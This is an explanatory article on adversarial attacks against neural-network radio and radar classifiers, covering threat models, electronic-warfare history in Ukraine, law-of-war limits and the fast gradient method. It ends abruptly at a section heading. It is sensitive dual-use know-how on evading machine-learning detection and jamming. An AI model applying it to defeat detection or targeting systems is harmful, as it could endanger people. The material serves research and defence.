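# Adversarial manipulation of radio signals against AI-based detection

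## How machines read radio signals and how they can be misled

Adversarial manipulation of radio signals means deliberately altering a transmitted or reflected radio wave so that a neural network analysing it gives the wrong answer. Neural networks can detect signals in noise, work out how a signal carries its data, tell apart two transmitters of the same model, and identify the object that produced a radar echo. But a very small change to the input, computed for the purpose, can change the label they output, a weakness researchers first documented in image recognition. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) was among the first papers to extend this finding to radio. The technique is related to jamming, which drowns out a signal, and spoofing, which supplies a false one, but it targets the classifier's learned rule for telling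 signals apart.

### From antenna to label

A Wi-Fi signal makes the voltage in an antenna swing back and forth about 2.4 billion times a second. This regular swing, the carrier, holds no information of its own. The information lies in how the transmitter varies the carrier's strength (its amplitude) and its position within the cycle (its phase), which engineers call modulation. A receiver therefore strips the carrier away, a step known as downconversion, and records what is left as pairs of numbers taken at regular instants. In each pair, I gives the size of the wave's cosine part and Q the size of its sine part, a quarter of a cycle apart. Together they fix the amplitude A and the phase φ:

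A = √(I² + Q²), φ = arctan(Q/I)

*IQ Sampling*, a chapter of Marc Lichtman's online software radio textbook PySDR, gives the example of I = 0.7 and Q = −0.4, which represent an amplitude of 0.806 and a phase of −29.7 degrees. A receiver with a sample rate of 2 MHz produces two million of these I/Q pairs every second. Without downconversion, it would have to sample at no less than twice the carrier frequency, which is at least 4.8 billion times a second for 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi.

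A neural network can take I/Q samples directly, or software can first turn them into a picture called a spectrogram. PySDR's *Frequency Domain* explains that the software cuts the samples into slices of, say, 1,024, applies a Fourier transform to each slice to find its power at each frequency, and stacks the results as rows, with colour showing power. A network designed for photographs can then process the spectrogram. However, an ordinary spectrogram keeps the magnitude at each frequency and drops the phase, and longer slices separate neighbouring frequencies better but blur the timing of events. Raw I/Q samples keep all this information, but *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are also highly sensitive to noise, timing errors and small errors in the receiver's tuning. The choice of input also matters to an attacker,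 because a perturbation computed against a network that works on samples in time does not necessarily fool one that works on frequencies. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) cites this result from earlier experiments.

The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable coefficients, called parameters. It takes in a signal as a list of numbers and outputs a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is its answer. Training adjusts the parameters on labelled examples so that the correct label gets the highest score as often as possible. Much of the early research on attacks used RML2016.10a, a public data set of simulated signals with 220,000 examples of 11 modulations. Each example has only 128 I/Q samples, or 256 numbers. At eight samples per transmitted symbol, the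 classifier has about sixteen symbols to work from.

### Four recognition tasks

The first step is to detect whether a signal is present. A simple detector adds up the power in a band of frequencies over a short time and reports a signal when the total passes a threshold. A low threshold causes false alarms, while a high one delays the report of a transmission's start. This detector has no learned rule to exploit, and adding a perturbation to a signal usually raises the total power, so the perturbation does little to hide the transmission and instead affects the later steps.

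A modulation classifier takes the signal isolated by the detector and identifies the scheme used to encode the data. In BPSK the transmitter switches the phase between two values, in QPSK among four, and in 16-QAM it uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase. When the signal's samples are plotted with I on one axis and Q on the other, each scheme forms its own pattern of clusters. An eavesdropper needs to know the scheme before trying to extract the message, and a network operator can use it to trace interference.

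Identifying the transmitter is harder, since two radios of the same model may send the same message with the same modulation. Their waveforms still differ slightly because mixers, oscillators and amplifiers all deviate a little from their specifications. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the typical results: an imbalance between I and Q, a small offset in carrier frequency, and distortion in the power amplifier. These defects do not disturb communication, but they leave a "fingerprint" that a network can learn. The fingerprint is attractive as an inexpensive way to authenticate small connected devices. It depends on how amplitude and phase vary together, so *SEI-SHIELD* (2026) feeds its network both I and Q. Misidentifying a transmitter can admit an impostor or lock out a legitimate device.

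Radar target recognition starts from a different kind of signal, the echo of a pulse that the radar itself sent out. The radar measures how long the echo takes to return. Because the pulse travels out and back at the speed of light c, an object at range R returns an echo after a delay of 2R/c. An echo that arrives after 100 microseconds has therefore come from 15 kilometres away. According to the US weather agency NOAA, its radars send pulses of 1.57 microseconds about 1,300 times a second, which means they transmit for a little over seven seconds in every hour and listen for the rest.

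A radar can measure an object's speed from the phase of its echoes. If the object moves closer or farther away between pulses, the length of the wave's path changes, so the echo returns at a slightly different point in its cycle. IEEE's *Doppler Radar* explains that the radar compares each echo with a stable internal reference. The rate at which the phase drifts is the Doppler shift, 2v/λ, where v is the speed of approach and λ is the wavelength. For a radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength, an object approaching at 30 metres a second produces a shift of 2,000 Hz. This method cannot detect sideways motion, which does not change the range, according to course material from UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research.

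Range and speed aren't enough to identify an object, so automatic target recognition uses finer detail: how the echo's strength varies along the object's length, the extra Doppler shifts from its rotors or wheels, or, with synthetic aperture radar, an image of the ground that the radar assembles from echoes along a flight path. Huang and colleagues treat identifying the waveform an unknown radar is sending as a separate problem, which has more in common with classifying modulations.

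### Decibels and the power ratios

Results in this field depend on the strength of the perturbation, which papers state as a ratio in decibels (dB). The decibel value of a ratio x is 10 log₁₀ x. Multiplying ratios therefore means adding their decibel values (PySDR, *Noise and Random Variables*). Doubling a power adds about 3 dB, multiplying it by ten adds 10 dB, and cutting it to a tenth subtracts 10 dB.

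The familiar ratio in radio is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), signal power divided by noise power; at 0 dB the two are equal. Sadeghi and Larsson added two more. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) divides the perturbation's power by the signal's, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) divides it by the noise's. With P for the perturbation, S for the signal and N for the noise, P/N = (P/S) × (S/N), and therefore in decibels

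PNR = PSR + SNR

A perturbation is more conspicuous when the signal is received with less noise. For example, a perturbation with a hundredth of the signal's power has a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −20 dB. If the signal arrives at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 dB, the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is −10 dB, so the perturbation has a tenth of the noise's power. If the same signal arrives at an SNR of 30 dB, the PNR is +10 dB and the perturbation has ten times the noise's power.

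Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation imperceptible, or nearly so, when its perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is at most 0 dB. Later work such as *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) similarly notes that a receiver is more likely to detect an attack as the PNR rises. The 0 dB threshold is only a rule of thumb, though, because detectability depends on more than power. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) plotted a perturbation added to a BPSK signal. It was hard to distinguish in the I samples, where the signal lay, but stood out as a train of box shapes in the Q samples.

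Flowers and colleagues also invert the ratio, dividing signal by perturbation, so a higher figure means a weaker attack. Their 10 dB is a PSR of −10 dB, so anyone comparing results across papers needs to check the sign.

### How a perturbation differs from noise

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal computed to change a network's output, usually from the network's own parameters or those of a similar network. Adesina and colleagues illustrate it with a QPSK signal that a classifier labels 16-QAM once the perturbation is added. The perturbation may have the same power as noise, but it differs from noise in its direction.

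The 256 numbers that enter the network can be treated as a single point in a 256-dimensional space, which the trained network has divided into regions, one or more for each label. Ordinary receiver noise, usually modeled as Gaussian, pushes the point in a random direction. On average, only 1/256 of the noise power falls along any one direction, including the direction of the nearest border. A computed perturbation concentrates its power toward a nearby border.

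Flowers and colleagues compared computed perturbations with Gaussian noise on a classifier trained with the 11 modulations of RML2016.10a. At a PSR of −10 dB, the computed perturbation drove accuracy below random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, roughly six times as much, to do equal damage. This factor is smaller than the 256 in the idealised picture, presumably because real borders curve and lie in many directions, and because the attack used a quick one-step approximation. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the network completely and whose perturbation did not have to pass through a radio channel.

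I think the contrast is clearer in a second experiment from the same paper, where more data helps against noise but can hurt against a perturbation.

A longer recording averages out noise but also gives an adversarial perturbation more samples to alter. Three researchers trained versions of one network that differed only in input length (128, 256 or 512 samples). On clean signals, the longest input gave the best accuracy. Once the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) rose above −15 dB, the order reversed and the longest input gave the worst accuracy.

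### How altering a signal differs from painting an object

An attacker can fool a camera by painting an object or sticking a pattern on it. Ambient light carries the pattern to the camera, the pattern stays in place from one frame to the next, and the practical limit is that a person should not notice it. A radio attacker has to transmit the change, and Adesina and colleagues describe three consequences. The channel weakens the perturbation and shifts its phase, so the receiver gets a different perturbation from the one transmitted. The attacker usually cannot submit trial inputs to the classifier and see its outputs, as one can with an online image service. One broadcast may also reach several receivers, each through a different channel.

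For a transmitter trying to escape an eavesdropper, Flowers and colleagues judge a perturbation by the bit error rate, which is the share of bits that the intended receiver gets wrong. Human perception isn't a suitable measure for radio signals because nobody judges I/Q samples by eye. A perturbation that defeats the eavesdropper is of little use to the sender if it also garbles the message.

Objects can be camouflaged against radar as well as against sight. The survey *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) covers shaping an object to deflect radar waves, coating it with absorbing material, and placing metal reflectors nearby to create false echoes. It also covers devices that retransmit a radar pulse with a delay to fake an object's range or with a frequency shift to fake its speed. Most of these methods corrupt the measurement itself and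 would also mislead a human operator. An adversarial perturbation can leave the measured range and speed correct but change the label the software gives the object.

### Where the perturbation enters

Flowers and colleagues sorted attacks by where the perturbation joins the signal. Flowers's thesis, *Adversarial RFML*, presents this as the first threat model to cover the goals and capabilities specific to machine learning on radio signals.

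With direct access, the attacker adds the perturbation to the numbers at the classifier's input, after the antenna and receiver have processed the signal. The perturbation reaches the classifier undistorted and never reaches the intended receiver. This is the worst case for the classifier, but in practice someone must already have broken into the receiving system, for example with malware. An attacker with that much control may have simpler options. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), a study of networks that infer human activity from Wi-Fi signals, found that attacks succeeded less often under constraints modelled on radio physics, and that unconstrained digital tests may overstate practical vulnerability.

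In what Flowers and colleagues call the self-protect case, the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal before sending it. The perturbation stays aligned with the signal, but both pass through the channel, and the friendly receiver gets the perturbation too.

A separate emitter can send the perturbation in place of the transmitter, an approach called cover. One well-equipped emitter could then shield several small transmitters that lack the power to protect themselves. The perturbation and the transmission combine only at the eavesdropper's antenna, and the emitter cannot count on synchronizing the two, so the perturbation has to work at any time offset. Flowers and colleagues did not test this case.

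These categories help in reading other papers, because the attack a paper describes can fall into a different category from the one it tests. Sadeghi and Larsson describe an attacker who transmits to the receiver, but they add the perturbation in software with no channel in between, and Flowers and colleagues class the work as direct access. Flowers and colleagues call their own self-protect results "over the air", but they simulated the channel, including noise and errors in timing and frequency, and transmitted no radio signals. Ma and colleagues also add their perturbations digitally, and say they do so to represent the worst case.

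Radar fits the scheme less well. An aircraft that alters its own echo is much like a self-protecting transmitter, except that no friendly receiver has to decode the echo, so the bit error rate doesn't limit how much the aircraft can alter it.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In transmitter identification, an untargeted attack makes a device unrecognisable and a targeted attack impersonates another device. Success rates for the two are not comparable. In the ten-transmitter system that Ma and colleagues test, for example, a classifier reduced to guessing evenly among the labels would give an untargeted attack a success rate of 90 per cent and a targeted one 10 per cent.

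Some wrong labels are also easier to cause than others. When Flowers and colleagues increased the perturbation on a single BPSK example, the classifier got the modulation wrong but kept choosing schemes from the same broad family. Causing it to choose a label outside that family would presumably take more power or a better method.

An attacker may know everything about the target network or almost nothing. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute the perturbation from them. An attacker without the parameters can train a surrogate model on similar signals, compute the perturbation against that model, and rely on the fact that different networks tend to make the same mistakes. Ma and colleagues add surrogate devices, which are radios of the same protocol that the attacker owns and can record freely.

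Researchers use "black-box" for attacks made without access to the target, but they disagree on what counts as access. Flowers and colleagues apply the term to an attacker who lacks the network but has its entire training data set, and they describe Sadeghi and Larsson's black-box attack this way. Ma and colleagues would call that attack grey-box, and reserve "black-box" for an attacker who has neither the network nor the data. This later definition is much closer to the situation of someone attacking a stranger's receiver.

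## How armed forces contest the electromagnetic spectrum

Armed forces have been attacking enemy receivers for more than a century, usually with little knowledge of how the equipment works. Electronic warfare is the military use of electromagnetic energy to sense, deny, deceive or protect, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides it into three parts. Electronic support finds and catalogues transmissions, electronic attack degrades or denies an enemy's use of the spectrum, and electronic protection keeps the spectrum usable for one's own side. Neural networks that classify modulations or identify transmitters perform electronic support. Misleading them is a form of electronic attack, although it also serves as protection when a sender does it to keep a transmission from being recognised.

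### Jamming, deception and silence

Noise jamming raises the noise at a receiver until the wanted signal disappears in it. Distance matters as much as power. In open air, received power falls with the square of the distance, so with similar antennas the ratio of jamming to signal at the receiver is

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the powers of the jammer and the friendly transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the receiver. Take a drone that is 5 kilometres from its operator and 250 metres from a jammer of equal power. It receives 400 times as much jamming as signal, or 26 dB. At the start of the same flight, with the operator close by and the jammer far away, the ratio runs the other way. Hills, buildings and directional antennas shift these figures a good deal.

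A radar signal travels out and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the range. Noise from a jammer aboard the target aircraft travels only one way, so it weakens with the square. At long range the jamming therefore swamps the echo. Each time the aircraft halves its distance, however, the echo grows sixteenfold and the jamming only fourfold, until the echo shows above the noise at what radar engineers call the burn-through range.

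Spoofing gives a receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of several satellites' signals. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so small timing errors in counterfeit signals produce large errors in position. A device can also deceive a radar by returning its pulse after a delay, and each microsecond of delay makes the false target appear 150 metres farther away. A simple repeater can create false targets only behind itself, because its copy always leaves after the real echo. To create one in front, a device has to predict the next pulse, which a radar can prevent by varying its timing or waveform.

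A decoy is a physical object that imitates something more valuable. In May 2023, photographs from Ukraine showed the wreckage of an American ADM-160B, a small air-launched decoy that can imitate the radar signature of a larger aircraft. New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* (2023) describes how air defence crews spend time and missiles on such decoys.

The simplest protection is radio silence, since support equipment cannot locate a transmitter that is off. Russian soldiers gave away their positions by using personal mobile phones early in the invasion, and New America reports that Ukrainian forces located and killed a general in this way. But a silent unit cannot call for help or search with radar. Jamming can also limit a force's own communications. Russian ground jammers disrupted Russian army radios, and commanders often chose to talk to their own troops rather than jam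 the Ukrainians.

### Chaff over Hamburg

On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped bundles of metallised paper strips, code-named Window and now called chaff. Each strip was about 27 centimetres long, half the wavelength of Germany's Würzburg radars, so it reflected their signals strongly, and the radars' screens filled with echoes. Britain lost 12 of 791 aircraft, well below its usual losses that year. British commanders had held Window back for more than a year for fear that Germany would copy it, and German commanders had held back the same technique, developed by their own engineers, for the same reason.

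German engineers responded by using the Doppler shift to distinguish bombers from the strips. A strip loses its forward speed within seconds and then drifts with the wind, while the bomber keeps going. At a wavelength of 54 centimetres, a bomber approaching at 100 metres a second shifts the echo by about 370 Hz, and a strip drifting at 10 metres a second shifts it by about 37 Hz. Night fighters also received a new radar with a wavelength of more than three metres, at which the short strips reflected little. In July 1944 a German crew landed one of these fighters in England by mistake, and the British soon began dropping longer strips.

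To use chaff, the British needed to know only the target radar's wavelength, which they learned from one captured aircraft. Learning a neural network's parameters, or finding a good substitute for them, requires far more knowledge of an enemy's equipment. But chaff was obvious to anyone looking at a radar screen, and a perturbation might not be.

### AeroScope and the imitation drones

In early 2022, Ukrainian units used commercial photography drones from the Chinese company DJI to direct artillery at Russian columns. DJI also sold AeroScope, a receiver for sites that need to keep drones away. It picks up an identifying message that DJI drones broadcast, which includes the positions of the drone and its operator. Ukraine's government came to believe that Russian forces were using AeroScope to find and kill drone operators. In October 2022, a spokesperson for Karlson, a Ukrainian air-intelligence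 unit, told C4ISRNet that the Russians could find its operators and begin to target them within five or six minutes. It is unclear how many operators died this way.

In March 2022 a Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked DJI to block the products that were helping Russia. DJI replied that its drones' broadcast could not be turned off. Drone researchers had quietly shown in 2018 that it could, and in early May programmers released a free program that switched it off using a command already in the firmware. According to a Ukrainian officer, DJI drones whose firmware no longer allowed this began to appear in June.

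Some Ukrainians went further and transmitted fake broadcasts for drones that did not exist, though the evidence for this is thinner. C4ISRNet mentioned only that software for imitating the broadcasts was available. A year later, New America wrote that Ukrainian operators had replicated DJI's signals and fooled the Russians into detecting drones that weren't there, but it did not give numbers or say how the Russians reacted.

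DJI's DroneID protocol made it easier to imitate a drone's signals. A team from Bochum and Saarbrücken reconstructed the protocol from DJI's firmware and the drones' radio signals. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security Vulnerabilities Detected in Drones Made by DJI* quotes team member Nico Schiller as saying that the data is unencrypted and that practically anyone can read the pilot's location. The team also found flaws that let a user change a drone's serial number. Encryption alone would not have been enough to prevent imitation, because it hides a message's contents but doesn't necessarily prove who sent it. A receiver that does not check the sender will accept any message in the right format.

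AeroScope decodes a drone's identifying message and displays the contents, without using a neural network. The Ukrainians changed or withheld that message. There was no learned boundary between labels to exploit, so the case isn't evidence that computed perturbations work in war. It also doesn't show that a neural drone detector would have failed under the same conditions. A drone with its identifying broadcast switched off still sends video and exchanges control signals with its operator, and a network trained on those waveforms could detect it. Similarly, a well-formatted message might not fool a network that detects the small hardware defects of a real DJI transmitter.

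The AeroScope case shows how people respond to an automatic identification system. Once Russian gunners aimed at the positions AeroScope gave them, Ukrainian operators had a strong reason to falsify its input, and they used the simplest method available. An army that relied on a neural network in the same role should expect its opponents to try switching off the signal and crudely imitating it before they try gradient-based attacks.

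### Shifting frequencies, cables and cameras

According to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), Russia first countered Ukraine's drones with large truck-mounted jammers. During 2023 the jammers shrank to personal devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms, while intercept teams identified the drones' frequencies so that the jammers could target them. The main target was the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small attack drone that its pilot steers by live video. The study, written for the French Institute of International Relations, is based partly on interviews in Ukraine.

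Drone makers moved to other frequencies. In 2023 most FPV drones used two bands, around 868 and 915 MHz. By 2025 they used frequencies from 300 or 400 MHz up to 1,200 MHz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre that draws on 38 interviews. Some drones also hop between frequencies during flight, and a growing number carry Ukrainian SIM cards so pilots can control them through the ordinary mobile network.

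A jammer is weaker at each frequency when it has to cover a wider range. If it spreads its power evenly over the 900 MHz between 300 and 1,200 MHz, a link that is 10 MHz wide receives one ninetieth of that power, a loss of almost 20 dB. An army can instead buy a separate jammer for each band, but drone makers can choose a new band faster than the army can order equipment. In Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones*, a Ukrainian electronic warfare officer describes examining the chip of a drone that his unit had failed to jam. The chip supported everything from 300 to 1,100 MHz, so a firmware update could move the drones anywhere in that range. His unit now orders jammers for bands that the Russians have not yet used.

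Ukrainian developers prefer to detect the exact frequency in use and jam only that, which saves power and spares friendly drones. The system must therefore recognize which of many signals belongs to an enemy drone before it transmits. But much of the trouble in 2025 was more basic. A consultant to a foundation that supplies the army told Ukrainska Pravda that units misused most of their equipment or jammed their own drones with it. Some soldiers had put the antennas inside metal boxes.

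Satellite navigation also went through a cycle of jamming and countermeasures. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian interference cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Russia meanwhile fitted its own weapons with antennas made of several elements. By combining the elements' outputs, a receiver can become almost insensitive to signals from a jammer's direction, and with more elements it can block more jammers. Ordinary noise jamming became much less effective against these receivers, so Ukrainian forces moved toward spoofing and sending corrupted data packets that overload the receiver's logic.

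Fibre-optic drones avoid the contest. The pilot's commands and the video travel through a thin cable that unwinds behind the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. Molloy dates the first documented Russian use to 7 March 2024. A Ukrainian manufacturer had built one in 2022, but 500 metres of cable then cost 1,000 dollars. By January 2026 the typical range was 15 to 25 kilometres, with some reports of 65. The spool makes the drone heavier and slower, and the cable catches on trees.

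Kostiuk and colleagues seem to overstate the effect of fibre-optic drones when they write in their summary that these drones made the electronic warfare race obsolete. In later chapters, they write more cautiously that cables have "partially neutralized" jamming equipment. Ukrainska Pravda found that radio-controlled FPV drones were still widespread in 2025. A jammer manufacturer with an interest in that conclusion checked the article's technical details, but one of Molloy's interviewees also says that radio-controlled drones are still relevant.

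A drone can also get around jamming by using its camera to lock on to a target. It then needs no pilot for the last stretch of the flight, where the jammer is closest and the ratio J/S is highest. Kostiuk and colleagues describe automatic target acquisition as a major change of 2025, though they also find that most AI at the front does narrow jobs such as tracking and final guidance, while people still make the decision to kill. The defender now faces a classifier that works on images, which a radio perturbation cannot reach.

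In 2026 Russia fitted some of its long-range Shahed attack drones with rear-mounted jammers to break the links of the cheap interceptor drones that Ukraine had begun using to bring them down. Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, Oleksiy Vyskub, confirmed this in May and said it was no great technological advance. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Upgrades Shahed Drones With EW Systems to Jam Ukrainian Defenses* (2026) also quotes Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian drones, who calls the results mixed and the numbers probably too small to matter. Ukraine's defence minister said that the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptors had doubled in four months. That figure comes from one of the combatants, but it suggests that the airborne jammers had not yet stopped the interceptors.

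### Where AI enters

An electronic support receiver near a front line picks up interleaved signals from many transmitters. Traditionally, software measures each radar pulse's direction, frequency, length and time of arrival, groups the pulses that seem to belong together, and looks up each group in a library of known emitters. This works well as long as emitters behave consistently. But JED's *Electronic warfare vying for control of the electromagnetic spectrum* (2026) notes that modern radars can change their waveforms quickly, which makes hostile emitters harder to locate and identify. The software can mistake one such radar's pulses for those of several radars, and it may find no library match for any of the groups.

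Machine learning could help both sort and recognise signals. A trained network can group signals by patterns that nobody specified as rules, and it may recognise a new waveform as a variant of one it has seen. But while a library search can report an unknown emitter when it finds no match, a plain classifier gives its highest-scoring label to any signal, even one unlike all its training data, unless its designers have added a way to reject such inputs. An opponent could exploit this weakness, which a library search does not have.

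The US Air Force wants this capability but evidently does not regard it as finished. In December 2026 William Bailey, then performing the duties of the service's acquisition chief, said its lines of effort included machine learning that can quickly characterise "novel, ambiguous and dynamic" emitters. *‘Integration is harder than invention’* (Harper, 2026) reports that Bailey asked companies for algorithms that are testable and explainable, that the Air Force can validate in a representative environment and update securely, and that commanders will trust. A network that a small computed signal can mislead would have trouble meeting those conditions, although Bailey did not mention adversarial attacks.

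The third use is to choose the countermeasure. Software can record an enemy waveform, analyze it and design interference to suit it, which needs less power than jamming with noise. Kostiuk and colleagues urge Ukraine to plan for "cognitive" systems that choose frequencies and data protocols as conditions change, because its present low-cost equipment may soon fail to keep up, but they do not describe such a system in service. A jammer cannot observe its effect inside the enemy's receiver, so the system has to infer whether it succeeded from what the enemy does next. An enemy who understands this can steer the system toward a poor choice by pretending to be jammed or by carrying on as if nothing had happened.

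### The American effort to update faster

The US Department of Defense's *Electromagnetic Spectrum Superiority Strategy* (2020) has five goals: superior equipment, a flexible and integrated infrastructure, trained forces, partnerships with allies and industry, and effective governance. An official quoted in C4ISRNet's *DoD unveils electromagnetic spectrum superiority strategy* (2020) stressed modular, software-based equipment that can do several jobs and is not tied to one aircraft or ship.

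*Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, criticised the US Defense Department for having no implementation plan or other oversight process to hold anyone accountable for the goals of its Electromagnetic Spectrum Superiority Strategy. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, signed a plan on 15 July 2021, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot compare it with results (Defense Daily, *Austin Signs Classified Implementation Plan for Electromagnetic Spectrum Superiority Strategy*). Under section 500f of title 10 of the US Code (copy on congress.wiki), the head of each armed service must evaluate every year through 2029 whether the service can perform the missions that the strategy requires.

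The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which the Air Force activated in June 2021, maintains mission data files, the digital libraries that aircraft use to identify and respond to threats. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, these files help a fighter such as the F-35 tell friend from foe by electromagnetic signature. If an enemy radar changes and the file does not, the aircraft may fail to recognise the radar. The Air Force used to update the files once or twice a year. During the Cold War, responding to a newly detected signal took weeks or months, because the recording had to go back to a laboratory and the fix had to be sent to the field.

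In September 2023 the wing's commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, set a far more ambitious target of sending out AI-enabled updates within three hours of a pilot detecting a new threat anywhere in the world, as Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) reported. Losey's *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (2024) reported Koslov's own assessment nine months later that more than half of the wing's 70 systems were at or below three hours. He added that the wing still needed the resources to process data on a wartime scale and get it back to the field.

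Koslov's successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, dropped the three-hour target. In DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming* (2024), he said that three hours was not fast enough and that a fixed target would encourage people to stop once they met it. Without a target, outsiders have less to measure the wing's progress against. A year later, Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) reported that the wing had halved the time for reprogramming waveforms in some cases, but did not give the times before or after. Weichel (2026), in *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing*, an official account of a visit in March 2026, describes the work but gives no times. The public record therefore does not show whether the wing can now meet the three-hour target across all its systems.

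It is also unclear how much of the speed comes from AI. After an exercise that began with a simulated "new complex emitter", the wing's chief engineer told Air Combat Command that AI tools that help with decisions could speed up the process in future. Fenner also described machine learning as something still to be introduced. The gains reported so far may come more from better organisation than from AI.

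Fast updates also leave less time for testing. An analyst can check a new library entry by reading it, but a retrained network may behave differently on signals unrelated to the new threat, so testers have to check it again on all of them. Bailey said the Air Force still has to deal with the problem of pacing test and evaluation to match fast software releases.

### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war permits a great deal of deception. Article 24 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 allows ruses of war. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions defines these as acts intended to mislead an adversary or induce reckless behaviour, provided that they break no other rule of armed conflict and do not invite the adversary to trust in protection under that law. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. False radar targets, false navigation signals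 aimed at a weapon and broadcasts that simulate nonexistent drones all fit this definition.

Article 37 defines perfidy as acts "inviting the confidence of an adversary" that he is entitled to protection under the law of armed conflict, or is obliged to grant it, with intent to betray that confidence. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by such acts. Its examples include pretending to surrender and pretending to be a civilian. A crew that announces its surrender by radio to lure the enemy into an ambush commits perfidy just as if it had raised a white flag. The same reasoning would cover a combat aircraft that imitates an airliner's identification signal to approach and attack.

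The Protocol gives some signals specific protection. Annex I provides for distinctive radio signals for medical transports and for the electronic identification of medical aircraft by radar. Article 38 prohibits improper use of these signals even if nobody is killed, injured or captured as a result, whereas the ban on perfidy applies only if someone is. Article 39 restricts the use of an enemy's flags, military emblems, insignia and uniforms but does not mention radio codes, so it does not plainly forbid imitating an enemy's identification signal. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States has signed but not ratified it. The Hague Regulations, which forbid killing or wounding "treacherously", do bind American forces.

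None of these texts mentions neural networks, but the distinction applies to them fairly well. A perturbation that makes a classifier label a fighter as background noise resembles camouflage. One designed to make it label the fighter as a medical aircraft, so that the fighter can get close enough to attack, looks like perfidy. The distinction is harder to apply when a weapon acts on the label with no person involved. Article 37 depends on what the adversary is led to believe, and lawyers could disagree about whether a program's false output counts as a belief of the people who deployed it.

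## Computing a small signal that changes a classifier's answer

An attacker has to compute an adversarial perturbation from the classifier or a substitute for it, which chaff and noise jamming don't require. In the simplest case, the attacker has a copy of the classifier and can calculate how changing each number in the input affects the classifier's answer.

### The fast gradient method

Training a network requires a measure of its error, called the loss. Modulation classifiers commonly use −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and it rises as p falls. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on a fixed set of signals, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the signal to raise the loss.

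Let x be the received signal, written as a list of numbers, and r the perturbation. If r is small, the loss changes almost in a straight line:

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + r·g

Here g is the gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss rises as each number in x increases. The product r·g is the sum of each entry of r times the matching entry of g. The software that trains networks can calculate g in a single pass.

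A perturbation's energy is the sum of the squares of its entries, so a power budget limits its length ‖r‖ to some value ε. Among all perturbations of that length, the one that raises the loss most points the same way as the gradient:

r = ε g / ‖g‖

This is the fast gradient method, which came to radio from image recognition. It raises the loss by about ε‖g‖. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker calculates the loss for that label and moves against its gradient. A common variant keeps only the sign of each entry of g and changes every number by the same magnitude, which suits a limit on how much each sample can change.

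Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, give the formula that turns a power ratio into the length ε:

ε = ‖x‖ √(PNR / (SNR + 1))

The ratios here are plain numbers, not decibels, and the 1 appears because the recorded signal x already contains noise. If the SNR is 10 dB and the PSR is −10 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power and the same power as the noise, so the PNR is 0 dB. As plain numbers, the SNR is 10 and the PNR is 1, which makes ε about 30 per cent of ‖x‖, so a perturbation with little power can have a fairly large amplitude.

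### Why aligned changes outdo random noise

Suppose that a perturbation changes each of 256 numbers, and each change raises the loss by 0.01. Together the changes raise the loss by 2.56, which cuts the probability of the correct label to about a thirteenth of its former value. With random noise of the same power, some changes raise the loss and others lower it, so most of the effects cancel. The typical size of the total change is √256 × 0.01, or 0.16, and half the time the noise lowers the loss.

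For an input of n numbers, a perturbation aligned with the loss gradient changes the loss √n times as much as typical noise of equal power. Noise would need n times the power to have the same effect, which is 24 dB more for 128 I/Q pairs and 33 dB more for 1,024. Measured advantages, such as the 8 dB that Flowers and colleagues found, are smaller because a real network's loss is approximately linear only near the original input.

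### The attack on VT-CNN2

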